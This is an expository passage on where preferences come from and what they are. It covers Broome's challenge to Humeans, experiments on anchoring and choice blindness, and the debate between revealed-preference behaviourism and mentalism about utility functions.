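It would also excuse some famous mistakes. In an experiment that Mamou discusses, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will save 200 of them to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when experimenters describe the first programme as one in which 400 people will die, most prefer the gamble. If being saved and not dying are different outcomes, these people aren't inconsistent.

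Transitivity still applies to the finely described outcomes. Maurice ranks home-having-turned-down-Rome above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, so he would be inconsistent if he preferred mountaineering to home-having-turned-down-Rome. But he can never face this choice, because if he could go mountaineering, staying at home would mean turning down mountaineering. So however he chooses, he can make himself consistent by having suitable preferences about choices that can't arise.

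Broome thinks we need a limit on redescription, and he suggests two. We could count outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could describe outcomes as finely as we like, but say that a rational person must be indifferent between some of them. Either way, the collector has to treat A the same whichever stamp she turned down, so she is inconsistent again. Maurice can still be consistent if it is reasonable to care about cowardice.

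Both limits imply that some preferences are unreasonable however well they fit with the person's other preferences, which a Humean denies. Broome, quoted by Mamou, concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean". An extreme Humean thinks that reason allows any pattern of preferences.

### What a Humean can answer

Mamou defends the moderate Humean by limiting what decision theory has to do. It checks whether an agent's preferences are consistent under a description that is supposed to include everything she cares about, but it doesn't determine which description is correct. Maurice can't say that the list of three outcomes and the list of four both capture exactly what he cares about, but a separate theory would have to determine which one does. Mamou admits that an argument against Humeans might still succeed within that theory. This seems to shift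 Broome's problem to the separate theory without solving it, since the collector can still insist on her six outcomes.

The philosopher James Dreier has a better reply, which Mamou also discusses. We should ask Maurice whether he cares about what he turns down. If he goes mountaineering because staying at home would be cowardly, he is right to count home as two outcomes. If he just hasn't noticed that his preferences go in a circle, he is irrational. The answer depends on what Maurice does care about, so we don't need to decide what he should care about.

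Dreier's test is to ask Maurice whether he prefers home-having-turned-down-Rome to mountaineering. Mamou objects that this test gives the wrong result for some other people. Mauricette has the same three preferences as Maurice, but hers arise because Rome makes her homesick if she knows she could have stayed at home. She needs to divide Rome into two outcomes, and a question about home won't reveal this. The objection is correct, but a Humean can ask her about Rome as well, which takes longer but is still a way of asking what she cares about.

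Sometimes we can check the answer. Gustafsson suggests that Maurice is really concerned with cowardice. If so, we can consider a case where staying at home wouldn't make him a coward, perhaps because he climbed a dangerous peak last week. If he still preferred to go mountaineering, we would have reason to doubt that explanation. Similarly, if people in the disease experiment saw both descriptions side by side, most would presumably say that they cared about the deaths and not the wording. They would then be inconsistent by their own standards.

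A moderate Humean can therefore say that an ordinary collector, who doesn't care which stamp she turned down, is inconsistent. He must also accept that a more unusual collector may be rational if she sincerely cares which stamp she turned down, or if she cares for its own sake about not being exploited. Broome thinks this counts heavily against the Humean's position, but a Humean who has already defended the man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays can probably accept it.

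The reply works only if what people care about isn't fully determined by what they choose. Suppose two collectors make the same choices among the three stamps, but only one of them cares about what she turns down. Her preferences are consistent and the other collector's are not. A Humean who thinks preferences are just patterns in choice can't distinguish the two collectors, and so has no good answer to Broome.

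## Where do people's preferences in fact come from?

The rules of consistency allow so many sets of preferences that they can't explain why a particular person has the ones she has. Economists and psychologists have looked for the causes. A cause isn't a ground, but some of their work bears on which preferences are ultimate. Some of it also suggests that people may have no settled preference until somebody asks them for one.

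### Fixed tastes and changing prices

People who say there is no arguing about tastes usually mean that reasoning can't settle a dispute that comes down to taste. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, read the proverb differently. They proposed that tastes hardly change over time and hardly differ between people, so we don't argue about them for the same reason we don't argue about the Rocky Mountains. On this view, if two people behave differently, an economist should look for a difference in their incomes or the prices they face.

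The more good music some people hear, the more they want. Stigler and Becker explain this without assuming that tastes change. They argue that a listener wants what they call music appreciation, not concerts for their own sake. She produces this appreciation herself out of time and skill, and she acquires the skill by listening.

Her utility is U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else. The function U never changes. The amount of appreciation she gets depends on the time she spends and on her skill, which grows with her past listening and her education. One more unit of appreciation costs her

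π = w/MP − A.

Here w is what an hour of her time is worth, MP is the extra appreciation she would get from another hour, and A is the value of the time she will save later because listening now makes her more skilled. Economists call π a shadow price, since she never pays it to anyone.

Suppose her time is worth £12 an hour, and ignore A for now. As a beginner she gets 2 units of appreciation from an hour, so each unit costs her £6. After some years she gets 4 units from an hour, so each unit costs £3. She now consumes more appreciation for the same reason that she would buy more apples if their price halved.

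She spends more time on music only if halving the price more than doubles the amount she wants. Suppose she used to consume 10 units a week, which took 5 hours. If she now wants 30 units, she needs 7.5 hours, but if she wants only 15, she needs 3.75. When she is young, A lowers the price further because she has many years left to use her skill.

Heroin has the opposite effect. Stigler and Becker suppose that the user wants euphoria, and that consuming it now makes it harder to produce later. Say a dose gives him 10 units of euphoria at first and 5 later. If he cuts his euphoria only from 10 units to 8, he needs 1.6 doses instead of one. He takes more heroin and gets less euphoria, although his tastes haven't changed. Similarly, they argue that people buy new fashions because they want social distinction, and old clothes stop providing it once everyone else wears them.

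On this theory, many preferences that look ultimate are instrumental. A woman who loves opera and her sister who finds it dull might want musical enjoyment equally and differ only in how much practice they have had. Chance events in their lives would then explain their skills and circumstances, but not what they ultimately want.

Because Stigler and Becker choose what the hidden goods are, they can make almost any behaviour fit fixed tastes by redescribing what people are after, just as the stamp collector could make any choices consistent by describing the stamps finely enough. They admit that nobody can prove their thesis directly and ask readers to judge it by its predictions. They predict, for example, that a tax on heroin would not reduce addicts' use of it much. But someone who thinks that heroin changes what people want would expect that too. Since the drug acts on the brain, it would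 be surprising if it left all of the user's wants unchanged.

Economists can drop the assumption that tastes are fixed and still have a theory of how preferences change. In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009), the philosopher Richard Bradley compares three such theories. The first explains every change in preference by new information. The second also allows changes in a person's prior beliefs, and the third, which is more general, allows changes in her fundamental desires.

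Stigler and Becker end by saying they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. Their account therefore leaves out much of what a person wants to know when she wonders where her tastes came from. Even if everyone shared the same ultimate tastes, we would still need to explain why people have those tastes and not others.

### Ranking bundles of properties

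In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) allow preferences to change even when a person learns nothing new. They assume that people prefer things because of the properties those things have, and that only some properties, which they call "motivationally salient", matter to a person at any one time.

Let M be the set of properties that matter to her now, and let M(x) be the bundle of those properties that x has. Her preferences then follow from a ranking of bundles, which they call a weighing relation:

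x ≽ y in state M if and only if M(x) ranks at least as high as M(y).

The ranking of bundles stays the same while M changes. Dietrich and List illustrate this with cakes. Suppose a woman ranks the bundles from best to worst: sweet and healthy, healthy only, sweet only, neither. She has to choose between a chocolate cake, which is sweet but unhealthy, and an oat cake, which is healthy but not sweet.

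| What matters to her | Chocolate cake | Oat cake | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetness | sweet | neither | chocolate cake |
| Sweetness and health | sweet | healthy | oat cake |

When health starts to matter to her, perhaps because she has had gallstones, her preference reverses. She may have known all along that chocolate cake was unhealthy, but she only now takes that into account.

Dietrich and List prove that two conditions are enough for a person's preferences to have this structure. First, she is indifferent between things that have the same salient properties. Second, her preference between two things stays the same when further properties become salient, as long as neither thing has any of them. The proof also assumes that if each of two sets could be the full set of properties salient to her, then so could the set of properties they share.

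Their model handles some cases better than a model in which only information changes. A man who is trying to give up drinking might refuse to enter a bar because he expects that, once inside, the attractions of wine would become salient and he would want some. After he left, he would again prefer not to drink. New information can't easily explain this, because he would still have that information after leaving.

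The model can be tested if a hypothesis is added to it, though it might seem able to explain anything. For example, if at most three properties can matter to someone at once, she can rank at most 2³ = 8 bundles, so anyone who strictly ranked nine cakes would refute that hypothesis.

It is less clear what it means for a property to matter. Dietrich and List apply their model to a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose both players rank bundles of payoffs by their totals. A player to whom only her own payoff is salient will defect, since she gets 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if he defects. A player to whom both payoffs are salient will cooperate, since the total is 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 3 instead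 of 2 if he defects.

On this account, the selfish player and the generous one have the same ranking of bundles and differ only in what is salient to them. But the selfish player may have thought carefully about what the other player stands to lose before taking the money. If so, salience can't just be attention. Dietrich and List leave it to psychologists to explain what salience is.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks this gap is serious. In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, he imagines someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste. If the coffee is in red cups and the tea in blue ones, we could predict her choice correctly by supposing that only the colour of the cup matters to her, even though the colour isn't part of her reason. We could exclude the colour by defining the salient properties as her reasons, but then we couldn't use salience to explain what reasons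 are, and we would lose the connection with attention, which was supposed to explain why preferences shift.

Schwarz also points out that the model leaves out many ordinary reasons. If you carry an umbrella because it is raining, the rain is your reason, but it doesn't make one outcome better than the other, since it rains either way. You prefer the outcome with the umbrella because you stay dry. He concludes that Dietrich and List describe the reasons that belong to a person's values, but not the facts that show her how to promote those values. This limitation matters less for tracing preferences back to ultimate ones, because the tracing ends at the reasons they do describe.

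He also doubts that shifts in salience explain the effects of wording, such as those in the disease experiment. The sure programme can be described by how many people it saves or by how many die, and both descriptions fit exactly the same outcomes. But Dietrich and List allow two differently described properties to apply to exactly the same things, so they could reply that one wording makes the survivors salient and the other the dead. In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016), they also allow properties that involve the context of a choice, such as being the polite thing to take. As Schwarz says, what matters to the person needn't change in such cases.

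Even a complete theory of salience would not explain the ranking of bundles. Dietrich and List say only that an agent adopts a ranking "in the first place". They add that we could regard it as a more fundamental preference, over things as the agent perceives them. It would then play much the same role as Stigler and Becker's fixed tastes, because both models use stable preferences to explain changing ones. If we ask the woman why she ranks health above sweetness, she may mention a further property, such as living longer, which we should then add to the model. If she can't, we have again reached the end of the chain.

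### When the answer depends on the question

Perhaps there isn't always a fixed ranking underneath. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported an experiment with pairs of bets that had nearly equal expected values. One pair was roughly as follows:

- The safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, worth $3.95 on average.
- The long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, worth $3.94 on average.

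Researchers showed 173 students pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot. They asked which bet in each pair the students would rather play, and later asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Many students chose the safe bet but set a higher price on the long shot. 127 of them did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet.

A student who would sell the safe bet for $4 and the long shot for $6 seems to value the long shot more, yet she would rather play the safe bet. Her preferences might go in a circle, like the stamp collector's, but more plausibly the two questions led her to think about the bets in different ways. When people have to name a sum of money, they probably give more weight to the sums they could win. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the effect would disappear with proper incentives, but it persisted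 in their own 1979 experiments.

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec mention another kind of reversal in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). People in one study judged two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and one who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drink-driving. Those who considered the candidates separately favoured the first, while those who compared them favoured the second. This reversal is easier to defend than the one with bets. It is hard to know whether 1,000 jobs is a lot until one sees another figure, so the people who compared the candidates had useful information that the others lacked.

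### Prices from a social security number

Ariely and colleagues tested whether an irrelevant number could change what people would pay. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, with an average shop price of about $70. For each product, the students wrote down whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. The students knew they might have to buy something based on their answers, and the rules of the sale made it best to answer honestly.

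Students with higher numbers offered much more. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Still, more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball and a highly rated wine above a lesser one. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness, because the general level of a student's offers was arbitrary but the offers made sense relative to one another.

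The students might not have known how much they would enjoy the products. To rule this out, Ariely and colleagues had people listen to an unpleasant noise before putting a price on it. They asked some of the 132 participants whether they would listen again for 10 cents, asked others whether they would do so for 50 cents, and asked the rest neither question. Everyone then stated the smallest payment they would accept for hearing 10, 30 or 60 seconds of the noise. On average, participants wanted 40 cents after the 10-cent question, 60 cents after the 50-cent question and 44 cents after neither. The gap between the 10-cent and 50-cent groups did not narrow over nine rounds, although participants in all groups asked for more money to hear a longer noise.

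In another experiment, 90 students turned the first three digits of their social security numbers into a payment for hearing the noise for five minutes. Those with lower numbers later asked for $3.55 on average, and those with higher numbers asked for $5.76. The students then ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. The digits made no detectable difference to this ranking, so students with higher numbers didn't seem to find the noise any worse.

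Earlier answers also affected later ones. Some students priced the noises from shortest to longest, and others from longest to shortest. The five-minute noise came second in both orders. Students who had started with the shorter noise asked for $5.56 to hear the five-minute one, and those who had started with the longer noise asked for $3.65. Each student seems to have chosen a first price without much basis and then adjusted it up or down.

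Ariely and colleagues suggest that a person may have a range of acceptable prices, say from $5 to $30 for a bottle of wine. She knows to buy the bottle at $3 and refuse it at $50. At $25, her preferences don't settle whether to buy, but she has to answer, and she treats her answer as a precedent. On this view, she is like the graduate who couldn't rank pottery and law, and the digits partly determine her answer, as a coin toss might have.

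This weakens the inference economists sometimes make from a person's orderly choices to stable underlying preferences. If she remembers her earlier choices and takes care not to contradict them, she can satisfy transitivity perfectly even though she made the first choice for no reason. The dealer couldn't exploit her, and a utility function would represent her choices, but that function might have been different if her social security number had been different.

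### Defending a choice one did not make

People can also be wrong about what they chose. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues, 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and picked the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the trials, he used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed only about 13% of the switches at the time, and no more than 26% even counting those who later said they had suspected something. Many explained why they preferred the face they had turned down, and some mentioned features that their original choice didn't have. The researchers call this failure to notice the switch choice blindness.

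False beliefs about past choices also affected later ones. In a 2014 study by Johansson, Hall and their colleagues, participants who chose again between the same faces became more likely to pick a face they had earlier rejected but believed they had chosen.

This can happen even with opinions that people care about. In a 2018 study by Thomas Strandberg, Hall, Johansson and two other colleagues, 140 people answered questions about political issues, and the experimenters secretly altered some of the answers to express the opposite view. The participants corrected only about half of the alterations. A week later, their opinions were still shifted towards the altered answers, and the shift was larger among those whom the experimenters had asked to argue for those answers.

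These experiments show that people can sincerely give reasons that played no part in producing their preference, and that giving those reasons can help create the preference. They don't show that people would defend anything they believed they had said, because many presumably had no strong preference when they chose a face or ticked a box, and participants caught half of the political alterations.

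### Does experience uncover preferences or make them?

Later experiments on prices have had mixed results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), repeated the consumer-products study with 78 students, using random numbers from a computer, and found no significant anchoring effect for any of the six products. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka report in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (2019) that Maniadis, Tufano and List also failed to reproduce an effect on the price of unpleasant experiences, and that studies in natural settings with real payments have found weak effects or none. However, Bergman and colleagues found an effect for five of six products in Sweden.

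Yoon and colleagues tried to find out why the results differed. In their first study, 116 students priced six items after seeing either digits from their social security numbers or a number from a deck of cards. Across the studies, the students with the highest numbers offered the following multiples of what those with the lowest numbers offered:

| Study | Highest fifth compared with lowest fifth |
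|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues | 2.2 to 3.5 times |
| Yoon and colleagues | 1.3 to 1.9 times |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | 0.8 to 0.9 times |

In their first study, Yoon and colleagues found that each extra dollar in an irrelevant number raised students' average offer by about 19 cents. The effect didn't differ significantly with the source of the number or how they recruited the students. In a second study, it also didn't matter whether they described the task as a class exercise or an experiment. Their pooled analysis confirmed the effect, and they found no sign that journals had published only the successful studies. Irrelevant numbers do seem to influence what people will pay, but usually by less than the original results suggested.

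Plott accepted that inexperienced people make odd choices, but in 1996 he proposed that they have stable preferences, which they discover through practice, feedback and incentives. This is known as the discovered preference hypothesis. The economist John List (not the List of the property model) found some support for it in the market for sports memorabilia. In a study published in 2003, he gave people one of two items of similar value and offered to exchange it for the other. If having an item made no difference to how much people liked it, about half should have accepted. Roughly 45% of professional dealers did, compared with about a quarter of ordinary visitors.

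These results show that experienced people are less attached to whatever they happen to be given. They don't show whether experience uncovered an existing preference or created a new one. A dealer has learned what things sell for, and she may hold every item mainly as something to exchange. Similarly, years of listening may have revealed how much the music lover could enjoy music, or they may have given her a taste for it.

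To test whether people discover their preferences or make them up, we could give them different starting points. If they discover them, the influence of the starting point should fade, whereas if they make them up, each person may settle near where she began. An auction run by Ariely and colleagues provides some evidence. They asked some groups to consider hearing the noise in exchange for 10 cents, and others in exchange for a dollar. Participants then bid against one another for the chance to be paid to listen, with the lowest bidders winning. Over nine rounds, bids within each group converged, but the 10-cent groups and the dollar groups stayed far apart. Participants earned an average of 8 cents per noise in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the dollar groups.

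That favours construction over discovery, at least for prices. But there were only 53 participants, the auction was short, and few people need a settled price for a high-pitched scream. Some researchers on consumer choice think that psychologists have put too much emphasis on construction. *The Synthesis of Preference* argues that inherent preferences, understood as dispositions, are common and important. Someone who had never tasted mango could already be disposed to like it without knowing what she would pay for one.

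### Prices and aims

Most of these experiments concern prices, and it is hard to have a definite view about a price. A woman deciding what a bottle of wine is worth to her has to compare it with everything else she could do with the money. She may be unable to do this and still have firm preferences about many other things. The digits changed what students charged for the noise without changing how annoying they found it compared with missing a bus. So the experiments give us little reason to think that Hume's man made up his hatred of pain when someone asked him about it, though he may well have no definite view about how much he would pay to avoid it.

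They do raise a doubt about utility functions. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. On a scale where water scores 0 and tea scores 1, coffee scores 0.7 if she likes it exactly as much as a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of water. Yoon and colleagues cite a 1989 study by Johnson and Schkade in which irrelevant numbers changed people's answers to such questions. If an irrelevant number could raise her answer from 70% to 80%, her ranking of the three drinks would still be a fact about her, but there might be no fact about how much she prefers one to another.

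Choice blindness is more troubling for anyone trying to identify ultimate preferences. People find out what they want for its own sake partly by asking themselves why they want things. If they can sincerely explain a choice they never made, some of the reasons they find may be invented. The man who says he exercises for his health might really do it because his friends do. He may still have ultimate preferences, but he may be wrong about what they are.

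Knowing what caused a preference is not enough to show that it is unjustified. As in Street's argument about natural selection, one must also say how the cause relates to the reasons for the preference. This is easy in the keyboard experiment. A student who learns that she offered $56 because of her social security number would agree that the number has nothing to do with keyboards, and that with another number she might have offered $16. She should stop trusting her figure, though she may have no better one.

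Other causes of a preference also help people learn whether it is worth having. A woman's gallstones may have caused her to care about healthy food, but being ill is also a good way to learn what illness is like. Years of listening may have caused someone to love string quartets, but listening is also almost the only way to find out whether they are worth loving. Pointing to how these preferences arose isn't enough to discredit them. A critic would have to argue that illness makes people exaggerate the importance of health, or that people come to love whatever they listen to for long enough.

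## Is a utility function a state of the agent or a summary of its choices?

A moderate Humean can answer Broome only if two stamp collectors who choose alike can still care about different things. Behaviourists about preference deny this, because they think a preference is just a pattern in what someone chooses or would choose, and a utility function is a compact description of that pattern. For a behaviourist, if one man runs for his health and another runs because his friends run, the two have the same preferences unless they would choose differently in some situation. Mentalists think preferences are real states of the agent that help to cause choices.

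### Samuelson's rule

The economist Paul Samuelson began the behaviourist programme in 1938. He wanted to drop what he called "the last vestiges of the utility analysis", as Guala (2019) reports in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*. Economists had already replaced quantities of pleasure with rankings, but nobody can observe a ranking either. Samuelson started instead from purchases, assuming that someone who chooses one batch of goods over another does not also choose the second over the first.

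Suppose apples and pears cost £1 each, and a woman with £10 buys six apples and four pears. She could have bought four apples and six pears for the same money, so economists say she has revealed a preference for the first basket. If she bought the second basket the next week at the same prices, she would break the rule. If apples had gone up to £2 and she had £14 to spend, she could buy the second basket without breaking the rule, because the first would cost £16.

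Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the rule in 1950 to exclude longer circles, like the stamp collector's, and showed that anyone who obeys the stronger version shops as if she had a utility function. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of purchases, although this line of research had begun as an attempt to remove utility from economics.

A mentalist can use these tools too. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) separates them from two claims that often accompany them: that choices are the only evidence economists should consider, and that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choice. The claim about evidence doesn't support the claim about preferences. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) points out that archaeologists dig up pots and pans but theorize about the people who used them.

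### Two diners at one pizzeria

The best-known objection to behaviourism is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Guala gives the example of two men who go to the same restaurant:

| | Prefers | Believes | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tony | Pizza Vesuvio | Vesuvio is closed | Bella Napoli |
| Vincent | Bella Napoli | both are open | Bella Napoli |

An observer who inferred their preferences from this one choice would be wrong about Tony. If someone told both men that Vesuvio was open, Tony would turn round and Vincent would keep walking.

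A behaviourist could define Tony's preference for Vesuvio by saying that he would go there if he believed it was open. But this definition relies on a belief, which is the kind of hidden state Samuelson's followers hoped to do without. Defining the belief by behaviour doesn't help, because we can infer what Tony believes from where he goes only if we already know where he wants to eat.

Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts that economists need beliefs, but only to describe a person's options. According to Beck's account of Thoma's proposal, the description must fit what the person believes and include any feature that would change their choice if they thought it was present or absent. On this description, Tony chose between Bella Napoli and a locked door, which reveals nothing about how he ranks the two restaurants when both are open. This solves the problem,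 but it means that Tony and Vincent made different choices, which nobody could tell by watching them.

Beck objects that the proposal brings preferences back under another name. He says that if a feature would change someone's choice, it would do so because she cares about it, so an economist who looks for such features is looking for what motivates her. Beck is probably right about why the feature matters, but a behaviourist can record that it changes her choices without explaining why.

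The proposal works less well for another of Sen's polite eaters, whom Dietrich and List discuss. This dinner guest takes the medium apple when the bowl holds a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small apple when the large one is gone. As with Maurice's holidays, we can make him consistent by redescribing his options, this time counting "the largest apple left" as a feature. Suppose a second guest makes the same choices because he is muddled. Under Thoma's rule, we must include the same feature for him, since it affects his choices too. Yet a moderate Humean wants to call only the second guest inconsistent.

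Dietrich and List think one explanation of a person's choices can be correct even when another fits them equally well. To find out which is correct, we could ask the guest, or see what he does at home, where Sen's guest takes the largest apple. A behaviourist can accept the second test, because taking an apple at home is also a choice. So the disagreement is about two guests who would make the same choices everywhere and differ only in what goes on inside them. Dietrich and List would say one may be polite and the other not, while a strict behaviourist has to say they have the same preferences.

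### Explaining a choice

People often explain a choice by citing a preference. But if preferring the vegetarian dish just means choosing it, then "he chose it because he preferred it" only means "he chose it because he chose it." Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that we can explain something without giving its cause, by showing that it belongs to a wider pattern. For example, a man's vegetarian lunch makes more sense once we know that he never orders meat.

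That is a real explanation, though a thin one. Some philosophers have tried to recover a causal explanation by saying that X causes Y if intervening to change X would change Y. By the independence rule, for example, a woman who prefers coffee to tea will also prefer a coin toss for coffee to a coin toss for tea. If preferences are choices, the causal explanation would be that the first choice causes the second, but Beck argues that it doesn't. If someone jogs her elbow as she reaches for the coffee and she picks up the tea, she will still choose the coin toss for coffee, because whatever led her towards coffee hasn't changed. A behaviourist may answer that picking up the tea this way isn't a choice. But to change what she really chooses, we would have to change whatever in her produces her choices, and a mentalist would call at least part of that her preference.

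Daniel Hausman, the philosopher who has most fully defended mentalism in economics, takes a preference to be a total comparative evaluation, which ranks options by everything the person considers relevant. One of his arguments comes from game theory. A player's first move may leave her opponent to choose between two outcomes. She needs a preference between those outcomes to decide on her move, but she never chooses between them herself. A behaviourist can reply that her preference is what she would choose if the decision were hers. This is reasonable, but it relies on facts about hypothetical choices, and something about the player has to make those facts true.

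In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen objected instead that economists use one ranking to represent a person's choices, her welfare and her view of what ought to be done. Someone who keeps a costly promise may choose what is worse for her, so we can't infer her welfare from her choices. Hausman can agree, since a person's total evaluation of her options may take her promises into account. But Sen's point is an objection to treating a utility function fitted to someone's choices as a measure of how well her life is going.

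Dietrich and List also have a general argument for mentalism. Scientists accept that electrons exist because their best theories of matter refer to them. The best theories of economic choice refer to preferences and beliefs, so we should accept, at least provisionally, that these exist too. Dietrich and List add that a state counts as mental if it plays the right role, whatever it is made of. A preference, for example, plays its role by motivating action.

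The comparison with electrons is weaker than it looks, because physicists can detect an electron in several ways, whereas economists have mostly inferred preferences from the choices that preferences are supposed to explain. The argument still challenges someone who, like Thoma, accepts that people have beliefs but treats their preferences as only a bookkeeping device, though she has a separate reason for treating the two differently.

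### Coffee, tea and an important meeting

*Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma 2021) gives the best current argument for behaviourism. In Thoma's example, she drinks coffee one morning because she prefers its taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. If a decision theorist lists her options as "coffee" and "tea", her choices seem inconsistent. To represent them as consistent, the theorist has to describe the outcomes in far more detail, including whether she has a meeting, how good the coffee is, whether the tea is running out and whether she is late.

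We ordinarily explain choices by simple attitudes, such as liking coffee or wanting to be calm. The preferences in a decision theorist's model are between options described in much more detail, and Thoma doubts that people usually have attitudes to those. When someone weighs her liking for coffee against her nerves and then drinks tea, nothing suggests that she also forms a preference for "tea before a meeting with enough left for her flatmate". Thoma concludes that the preferences in the model only summarise the person's choices, though we can use them to work out the simpler attitudes behind those choices.

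Treating preferences as just a summary of choices has the advantage of generality, because an economist can ignore how the choices are made. People choose from habit, on impulse and after long thought, and economists have applied the same theory to rats and pigeons.

Beck answers that a preference need not be a conscious attitude and could be the whole mechanism that makes Thoma choose coffee on quiet mornings and tea before meetings. He imagines someone who observes her only on quiet mornings and fits a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea. The function matches every choice so far, but it is wrong about the mechanism. This is a good objection to the view that preferences summarise only actual choices. But Thoma includes hypothetical choices, so she can also say the function is wrong, because she would have chosen tea if she had had a meeting.

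Thoma's argument accepts more mental states than the word "behaviourism" suggests. The liking for coffee and the wish for calm are real, and they cause what the agent does. They are also much closer to ultimate preferences than anything in the decision theorist's model. So someone could accept everything Thoma says about utility functions and still ask, with Hume, whether anything justifies the hatred of pain.

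### Dispositions and real patterns

Behaviourists who rely on what people would choose are talking about dispositions, and Guala thinks preferences are dispositions. Salt has a disposition to dissolve in water, and we can know this without knowing any chemistry. Tony's preference about pizza is similar. Pepperoni pizza once made him ill, and the next time it is offered he refuses because the thought of it makes him feel sick. The time after that, he remembers the illness and decides against it, and later he refuses out of habit. We can correctly say throughout that he prefers not to eat it, even though three different mechanisms produce his refusals.

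Guala rejects mentalism as well, because the mechanism needn't be psychological. Suppose a hiring committee has three members, who rank the candidates Smith, Jones and Brown as follows:

- Smith, Jones, Brown
- Brown, Smith, Jones
- Jones, Brown, Smith

When a committee of three votes on two candidates at a time, Smith can beat Jones, Jones can beat Brown and Brown can beat Smith, each by two votes to one. The committee's preferences are then circular, even though each member's are consistent. A person choosing between cars can have circular preferences too, if she compares two at a time and always picks the one that is better on at least two of comfort, speed and price. She might avoid this by thinking harder about how much each feature matters, but the committee needs a different voting rule.

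Dietrich and List could reply that the committee has mental states too, if having one only requires playing the right role. The dispute is then partly about what "mental" means. Guala's account still shows why we can't infer much about an agent's internal workings from the structure of its preferences.

In *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), Erik Angner rejects Hausman's definition of preference and argues that economic theory doesn't need an explicit one. Geometers likewise prove theorems about points without saying what a point is. This may be enough for economics, but it doesn't explain what makes it true that someone hates pain.

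The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a way to treat preferences as real without finding a separate state for each one. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argues that data contain a real pattern if we can describe them more briefly than by listing every item. A picture of five black squares with a few stray dots contains a real pattern, because "five black squares, except here and here" is shorter than a list of all the dots. Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in what people do.

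Preferences can compress choices a great deal. There are 124,750 ways to pair up 500 outcomes, but if someone's choices are consistent, 500 numbers are enough to predict all of them. If the choices were random, no such short description would work. Dennett's test therefore gives us a reason to say that some agents have utility functions and others don't, which is more than a behaviourist gets from calling any consistent list of choices a preference. But he also allows that two people may find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions. One might say that a man wants to be healthy but is weak-willed, and the other that he mostly wants to eat cake, and there need not be any further fact that makes one of them right.

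### What the theorem leaves open

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't settle the dispute, because a person's utility function represents her preferences whether those are patterns in her choices or mental states.

Nor is expected utility the only description that fits. Take the drinker whose scores are 0 for water, 0.7 for coffee and 1 for tea. Now replace each score u with 2ᵘ, so that water gets 1, tea gets 2 and coffee gets about 1.62. Instead of averaging the scores in a gamble, raise each one to the power of its probability and multiply the results. A gamble with a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of water then scores

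2^0.7 × 1^0.3 ≈ 1.62,

the same as coffee. This method ranks every gamble exactly as expected utility does. On the old scale coffee was seven tenths of the way from water to tea, and on the new one it is about 62% of the way. The drinker's preferences don't tell us which scale, if either, is in her head.

The same problem affects beliefs. Some representation theorems start from preferences alone and derive both a utility function and a set of probabilities. Lyle Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000), shows that we could give the agent degrees of belief that run from 1 to 10, replacing each probability p with b = 9p + 1. If she thinks rain has a 30% chance, b is 3.7 for rain and 7.3 for no rain. These add up to 11, so they aren't probabilities. But if she weights each utility by b − 1, every option scores nine times its expected utility, so the ranking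 stays the same.

The usual description is simpler, which may be a good reason to prefer it, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. A mentalist needs other evidence that the agent really averages utilities, perhaps from how she reasons or how her brain works. Observers who allow that she makes mistakes have even more descriptions to choose from, since very different aims can then fit the same behaviour.

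### Does utility have to be about whole worlds?

It is especially hard to believe that people's minds contain utility functions if each outcome is a complete physical state of the universe, so that the function must take in every particle and return a number. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, calls this view reductive utility and argues against it in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020).

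Demski thinks we should start from the things an agent can think about and attach values to those. A woman can care about her kitchen table without having any view about which arrangements of particles count as a table. He also objects to requiring that an agent be able to compute the utility of a complete world. Suppose the woman wants someone to press a certain button, no matter when, and the future is endless. However much of a world's history she checks, the first press might still come later, so no procedure could identify every world where nobody ever presses it. She can still think it 60% likely that someone will press the button, and want it to happen.

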